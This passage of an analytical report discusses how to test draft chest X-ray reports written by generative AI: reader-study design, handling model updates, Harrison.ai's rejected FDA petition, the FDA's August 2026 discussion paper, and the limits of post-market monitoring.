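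In the second stage, the group runs the model in shadow deployment on 3,000 consecutive patients at six hospitals. Experts compare each draft with the images and the signed report. These comparisons give an error rate for ordinary patients and may expose kinds of error that nobody thought to list.

Signed reports are an imperfect reference standard, but CT scans can help. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used X-rays from 478 emergency patients, who typically had a chest CT on the same day, and had three thoracic radiologists assess the AI and human reports. But patients who get a CT tend to be sicker than those who don't, so the investigators should report results for these patients separately.

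The third stage is a split-plot reader study with 24 radiologists in six groups of four. Each group has its own block of 200 X-rays. Every radiologist reports each X-ray in the block twice, once with a draft and once without, in sessions at least four weeks apart. Half of the X-rays in each block have drafts in the first session, and the other half have them in the second.

| X-rays | In each block | In all six blocks | Purpose |
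|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive ordinary patients | 100 | 600 | Errors and reporting time in a realistic mix |
| Ten dangerous findings, 6 cases each | 60 | 360 | A check for large losses on any of them |
| Other findings, chosen at random | 20 | 120 | A sample of the long list |
| Drafts with a planted error | 20 | 120 | What radiologists do when the draft is wrong |

The study produces 9,600 signed reports. At Northwestern's average times, each radiologist would spend about 19 hours on it.

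Scoring takes longer, since two experts spending two minutes on each report would need 320 hours apiece. A language model could screen the reports first, leaving the experts to score every report it flags and a random sample of the rest. The screening model should come from a different developer than the model under test. The language model that judged the liver MRI reports was stricter than the radiologists, passing 61.8% of the AI reports, and a screening tool is safer if it errs toward strictness. Even a strict model can miss an error, so the random sample is essential.

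The main outcome is the share of signed reports with at least one clinically significant error, leaving out the cases with planted errors. The group sets a margin of two percentage points. With the following assumptions, the study has about an 80% chance of success if drafts make no difference on average:

- Radiologists make a significant error in 10% of unaided reports on this difficult set.
- Each radiologist's errors on the same X-ray have a correlation of 0.4 between the two sessions.
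- The changes that drafts cause in different radiologists' results on the same X-ray have a correlation of 0.1.
- The true effect of drafts varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of two points.

A small pilot study should check these values, because the required number of cases depends heavily on them.

The study is much less precise for any one dangerous finding. With 36 cases and four readers per case, the margin of error on a change in sensitivity would be about six points. That is enough to detect a very large drop, but the larger test in the first stage has to detect smaller ones.

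Half of the planted errors should be omissions. Since the same radiologists also report those X-rays unaided, the investigators can measure the harm directly. Suppose radiologists find 80% of the abnormalities on their own but only 60% when the draft leaves them out. If the model omits such findings in 10% of cases in the first stage, omissions lower overall sensitivity by about two percentage points. The investigators can compare that loss with the gain from findings that drafts help radiologists catch.

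This study covers only one kind of examination. A hospital that wants drafts for 20 kinds of examination would need 192,000 readings if it repeated the third stage for each. It could reasonably combine some closely related examinations, such as wrist and ankle X-rays, but not chest X-rays and brain MRI scans.

### What to repeat after a model update

Repeating all three stages for every new version would be impractical, and some parts don't depend on the model.

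| Part of the study | Repeat after a model update? |
|---|---|
| Reference standard for the test cases | No |
| Dangerous findings, repeated runs, and missing or swapped images | Always |
| Shadow deployment | Always, on new patients |
| Reports written without drafts | Not usually, but they become outdated as radiologists and their work change |
| Reports written with drafts, including planted errors | When the drafts contain different errors or present findings differently |

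Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* makes a similar distinction for interactive devices. Developers can reuse fixed benchmarks after an update, but a major update may require new data from users, because a different answer from the model changes what the user does next. Dr Dreyer, a speaker at the FDA's advisory committee, also recommended validating changes to the foundation model separately from monitoring the device's performance.

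Two versions of a model can have nearly equal scores but produce different drafts. Suppose the old version found 124 of 138 collapsed lungs and the new one found 123. The new version may have missed eight that the old one found and found seven that the old one missed. If those eight are cases that radiologists also tend to miss, the signed reports could get worse. Investigators should therefore compare the versions case by case, along with the length and wording of the drafts.

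The planted errors allow a rough forecast of a new version's effect without new readers. If the new version omits findings in 5% of cases instead of 10%, and an omission still lowers detection by 20 points, the average loss in detection falls from two points to one. The forecast depends on radiologists trusting the new drafts no more than the old ones, which is doubtful if the new drafts are noticeably better or worded more confidently.

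In that case the group could run a smaller study in which eight of the original radiologists report their two blocks again with the new drafts. This would take 1,600 readings, a sixth of the original number, and the margin of error on the change in error rate would be about 2.4 points. The study could detect a large rise in the error rate but couldn't establish noninferiority within two points, so a version that drafts very differently would need the full third stage again. Until the results were in, the group would have to keep using the old version, which is possible only if the developer still offers it.

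## Proposals for testing generative devices before and after release

If a company has to repeat even part of a reader study after each model update, the version it sells may always be out of date. Some companies have therefore asked the FDA to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency rejected one such proposal for radiology software in April 2026, but in August it raised a similar idea itself for generative devices.

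### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai's petition, filed on 22 October 2025, would have let companies with a suitable earlier clearance skip some new 510(k)s. In return, they would have had to write a monitoring plan, let hospitals export the AI's results, and sell only to sites that train their staff and know which staff members can interpret the images unaided.

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients miss out on useful software. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which it published after the FDA's decision, the company says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Its own nine American clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, while radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. The petition's explanation, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S.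 FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, is that the American process leads makers to seek clearance for a few narrowly defined tasks.

American hospitals get narrower products, but their patients may not get worse care as a result, because most of the European products in Antonissen and colleagues' survey had no published evidence of an effect on diagnoses or patients.

### Comments on the petition

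Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Innolitics (2026) analysed 20 of them and counted six supporters, six opponents and eight who wanted conditions. These tallies are only a rough guide, because Innolitics counted the American College of Radiology as an opponent even though the College's letter mostly sets out conditions for granting the petition.

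In that letter, the American College of Radiology (2026) conceded that reader studies may matter less, and that the FDA could accept standalone tests instead, if only people qualified to interpret images on their own can use the software. The evidence on automation bias is against this, since wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Thomas Dratsch's experiment. A doctor qualified to read an X-ray without help may still rely on an answer that is already on the screen.

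The College was stricter about new technology. It argued that clearance of a narrow program shouldn't let a company skip review for a device that contains a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new device does a similarly narrow task. It also argued that clearance for chest X-rays shouldn't count towards chest CT.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright, partly because radiology software can miss a finding without appearing to malfunction. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit research group, added in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that routine testing might reveal a problem only after it had harmed many patients. It cited computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, which hospitals adopted widely before anyone had shown that it helped.

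### The FDA's refusal

The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice a harmful change in a device because they look at the images themselves. Carey reports that the agency disagreed. An individual patient's true diagnosis may remain unknown until the software's error has already led to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, for example, a radiologist can't be certain whether a mark is right without a biopsy.

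This is the FDA's best reason, and it applies even more strongly to omissions. A false mark may lead to a biopsy that exposes the error, but when a device leaves a cancer unmarked, nobody has a reason to order one. Leaving a nodule out of a draft report is the same kind of error.

The FDA also doubted that one clearance proves a company can test its next product properly. It looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that its reviewers had put every one on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had an earlier authorisation. Harrison.ai, by contrast, concludes from the same finding that the FDA's expectations need a closer look.

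The figure is good evidence that experienced companies still submit flawed test results. It is weaker evidence that the review protects patients, because the FDA eventually cleared all these devices, and a company can sometimes resolve a hold by improving its analysis rather than its device. The agency could help settle the argument by publishing what companies changed in response to the holds.

The FDA also objected that, under the petition, each company would have judged its own risks and chosen its own monitoring, and the agency would have had no way to check the plans. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency concluded that it could not legally grant the exemption.

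After the refusal, Harrison.ai backed several ideas from the public comments. It wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries and to treat time saved as a clinical benefit. Both changes seem reasonable, provided the foreign patients and scanners resemble American ones and accuracy doesn't fall. It also wants standalone tests to replace multiple-reader, multiple-case studies as the main evidence, arguing that clinicians routinely verify AI output. But reader studies measure whether clinicians verify that output well enough.

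### Change control plans

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, like the one for a2z's triage software, a company sets out in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve.

A plan for a drafting device could similarly let the company move to a newer foundation model if the new drafts were at least as accurate on ten dangerous findings and contained no more invented findings than the old drafts. The plan would also need a rule for how much the drafts could change before radiologists had to test them again. That rule would be hard to write, because nobody knows how much the wording must change to affect what radiologists accept.

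These plans work better for changes the company makes itself than for updates by the developer of a commercial model. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a standalone test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

Harrison.ai objects that change control plans do not change the evidence a broad product needs for its first clearance. RSNA, by contrast, objects that the plans are voluntary and rely on companies to monitor themselves. It wants the FDA to make the plans mandatory and to let radiologists report problems directly to the agency and request changes to a plan.

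### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance. It states that it sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions and doesn't address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

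Formal policy could be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. The first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The rules for devices that draft reports may likewise take shape in the FDA's decisions on the first few products.

The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The axis for independence has four steps, which might look like this in radiology:

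| What the software does | Possible radiology example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A draft that describes the findings |
| Directs someone to act | A draft that recommends an urgent CT scan |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Software that orders the scan once a radiologist agrees |
| Acts alone | Software that sends out a normal report nobody has read |

The FDA's examples show that purely informational outputs can differ in risk. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. The FDA would also judge directiveness by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make an instruction less directive, and the label "for radiologist review" presumably wouldn't either.

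A drafting device would probably belong in the first or second step for independence and near the top for harm, since a draft could omit a collapsed lung. The FDA suggests that the same output may be riskier for a generalist than for a specialist, so a draft that an emergency doctor acts on would rank higher than one a radiologist edits.

The grid is hard to apply to software that drafts reports. If a radiologist signs a draft without checking it, the software has in effect operated without supervision, whatever its maker intended. The FDA would use a device's place in the grid to decide how much evidence it needs, but finding that place already requires a study with radiologists to measure how far they rely on the drafts.

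The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, worries that a small difference in how a company describes a device could lead to a large difference in its regulatory burden (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Companies might then design products around the framework's boundaries instead of the risks. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

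### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA is considering two kinds of pre-release evidence: benchmarking and what it calls clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means non-clinical tests that investigators can run quickly and repeat. The first column below lists the ten elements as Innolitics gives them, and the second shows how each might apply to chest X-ray drafts.

| Element | Possible test for a drafting device |
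|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Does the draft flag a collapsed lung as urgent? |
| Scope maintenance | Does the device reject a child's X-ray if it is only for adults? |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Does the draft express doubt about a faint shadow? |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Does its follow-up advice match current guidelines? |
| Information gathering and analysis | Does it take account of the earlier X-ray and the patient's symptoms? |
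| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Is the nodule's size correct? |
| Communication and comprehension | Does the wording make a doubtful finding sound certain? |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Do repeated runs report the same findings? |
| Subgroup performance | Is the device as accurate for women as for men? |
| Agentic competencies | If it fetches earlier images itself, does it notice when that fails? |

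The FDA's list suits a medical chatbot better than a device that reads images. It covers empathy, emotional manipulation and long conversations, but has no separate element for identifying what is on the X-ray, which is the main skill of a drafting device. The FDA includes automation bias under communication, but a test without users can only check whether a draft sounds overconfident, not whether a radiologist believes it.

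The FDA would test the final device as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the prompt, guardrails and interface can all affect performance. The final device is the right thing to test, but a general-purpose assistant fits this scheme badly because when a radiologist pastes an X-ray into one, nobody has configured a final device that anyone could have tested.

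A device's maker may know little about the model inside it. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe its architecture, training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness. A master file could help establish whether the test cases were in the model's training data. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The incentive is probably weaker if medicine is a small part of their business.

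### Where a reader study would fit

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. None of them is called a reader study, and most would not involve a radiologist editing a draft.

| Form | What it could mean for draft reports | Would radiologists edit the drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Running the device on stored X-rays | Only if the maker designs it that way |
| Shadow deployment | Drafting on live cases and hiding the drafts | No |
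| Standardised patient interactions | Conversations with trained actors | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Experts judge drafts for real cases | Not necessarily |
| Prospective study | Radiologists use drafts for new patients | Yes |

A reader study would fit best under retrospective evaluation, using stored X-rays and treating the signed report as the outcome. The FDA leaves room for this. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency notes that the right thing to evaluate may sometimes be the human and the AI as a team. But if the FDA let makers choose what to evaluate, a company could run the device on old cases, then in shadow deployment, and have experts grade the drafts without learning whether those drafts make radiologists' reports better or worse.

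The Chamber asked for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. For a drafting device, it is a good way to measure the accuracy of drafts on ordinary patients, but it can't measure how the drafts affect radiologists, who never see them.

The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review. If an emergency doctor interprets X-rays alone at night and a radiologist checks them in the morning, a draft that is worse than a radiologist's report could still help the emergency doctor. Comparing the device with that care is fair, but the study's readers would then have to be emergency doctors.

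### Licensing a device like a doctor

The FDA's approach draws on how hospitals and licensing boards evaluate clinicians. Innolitics names three works that the agency cites: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Lenz describes the clinical model as medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible case, just as nobody tests a doctor that way.

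The analogy with medical training suits report drafting unusually well, because trainee radiologists already write preliminary reports for a senior colleague to correct and sign. A model could start the same way, with a second doctor checking every report and supervision easing as its record of good performance grew. That would be more cautious than the usual plan for drafting devices, in which one radiologist edits and signs each report from the first day.

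The analogy is weaker for exams. An examiner can infer a lot from 200 questions because people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. The study of Spanish specialist exams and the benchmarks without images suggest that this is less true of models, so a model's passing score supports fewer conclusions about cases that weren't in the exam.

A senior radiologist gets to know a trainee's weak points and can ask why they wrote something. Trainees differ, so one trainee's blind spot affects a single hospital, while a model's affects every hospital that uses it. An update can also suddenly replace a familiar weakness with a new one.

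The Chamber objects to the word "competency". It argues that investigators should establish which clinical tasks a device does reliably and where it fails, without implying that the device has general, human-like competence. Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also criticises the FDA for not explaining how a maker of a generative device should decide in advance what counts as good enough. That gap matters more than the terminology, because nobody has yet agreed on a pass mark for draft reports equivalent to a licensing board's.

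### Trading evidence for monitoring

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) and rely more on monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, has lobbied for this trade-off since 2024. It argues that a study before release covers one model version and one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as long as people use the device and can find failures that nobody predicted.

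An FDA pilot called TEMPO, described by MedTech Dive, offers some precedent for relying on data collected after release. Participating companies are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data, and one of them offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. But Lenz writes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, and that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

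In April, the FDA cited the limitations of post-market monitoring as a reason to refuse Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The August idea may look inconsistent with that refusal, but the FDA would still authorise each device and would know what remained uncertain, whereas the petition would have exempted devices from FDA review before sale.

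Whether the trade is good depends on what the company doesn't know. A few months of monitoring can show whether 5% or 6% of its drafts contain an error at an ordinary hospital, but monitoring may never show whether radiologists overlook the nodules those drafts omit.

### What monitoring can detect

The FDA says that after release, a company could rerun its benchmarks on a schedule or after an update, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the model.

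Rerunning a benchmark is the quickest way to notice that the model has changed, because the test cases stay the same, though the company has to allow for normal variation between runs. It can't detect a change in the hospital's patients or in how carefully radiologists check the drafts, since the benchmark includes neither.

Reviewing a sample works well for common errors. Suppose a hospital reports about 12,000 chest X-rays a month, experts review 200 random drafts each month, and the rate of serious errors rises from 5% to 8%. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the experts would need to review about 380 drafts for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That takes nearly two months, during which the model writes about 700 more faulty drafts than it would have at the old rate. For a finding that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 patients, the sample would include about one case every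 five months, far too few to detect a similar rise in errors on that finding.

Drift monitoring covers every case but measures accuracy only indirectly. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, software can detect that the images look different, but not whether the draft reports have become less accurate. The National Center for Health Research cites work showing that even the start of a shift can be hard to detect.

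All these methods would be easier if the true diagnosis arrived promptly. In radiology that depends on the error:

| Error in the signed report | What may reveal it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Missed collapsed lung | The patient gets worse, or another X-ray shows it | Hours to days |
| Nodule that isn't there | A follow-up CT scan | Weeks to months |
| Missed early lung cancer | Symptoms or a later scan | Months to years |
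| Invented old rib fracture | Usually nothing | Probably never |

Doctors tend to discover false findings sooner than missed ones because they follow up on what a report mentions. A company that adjusts its model to avoid the errors it hears about could therefore make the model worse. The model would report fewer false nodules but probably also fewer real ones, and the missed cancers might not be discovered for a year or more.

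Many hospitals would probably use radiologists' edits to the drafts as a convenient substitute for ground truth, but these can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule and the drafts omit it in 100 cases. Radiologists notice and correct 60 of the omissions, leaving 40 nodules missed. A year later, the drafts omit just as many nodules, but the radiologists trust them more and notice only 30. The number of corrections has halved, which makes the model appear to have improved, while the number of missed nodules has risen from 40 to 70.

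A hospital can measure how drafts change radiologists' reports by withholding the draft for a random 10% of X-rays. Suppose radiologists report a nodule on 3% of X-rays without a draft and on 2.5% with one. A year of the hospital's data would very probably show that this difference was not due to chance, even if nobody knew which patients had nodules. The hospital would then need follow-up scans to tell whether the drafts were preventing false alarms or causing radiologists to miss real nodules. The hospital would lose a tenth of the time that drafts save, and the method works only for findings that are fairly common.

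### Who would do the monitoring

By early November the FDA had received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, providers and device companies. The American College of Radiology told its members that it was preparing a response.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for tests before release. After release, the developer may know which model version produced a draft, but the hospital has the follow-up scans and biopsy results, so neither can monitor accuracy properly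 without the other.

Hospitals also have little reason to volunteer. In its letter on the petition, the American College of Radiology pointed out that nobody pays radiology practices to monitor AI, and that small practices may be unable to do it. The College also considers the FDA's existing database of device problems inadequate for this purpose because it relies on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely files a complaint and instead just writes what they believe in the report.

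The College would require makers of exempted devices to take part in an independent national registry that compares performance between hospitals. It has a stake in the proposal because it runs such a registry, Assess-AI, but the proposal is sound because a finding that turns up once in five months in one hospital's sample would turn up 20 times a month across similar samples from 100 hospitals. The National Center for Health Research asked for public summaries of how exempted devices perform, and for evidence that software used in clinical decisions improves patient outcomes.

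Professional standards may arrive before federal ones. The American College of Radiology's council approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). The College intends the parameter to inform a future accreditation programme that would require practices to manage the quality of their AI before, during and after deployment.

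RSNA also asked for long-term access to earlier versions of the software. A hospital investigating a missed cancer two years later would want to run the version that drafted the report, but a commercial developer may have withdrawn that version by then.
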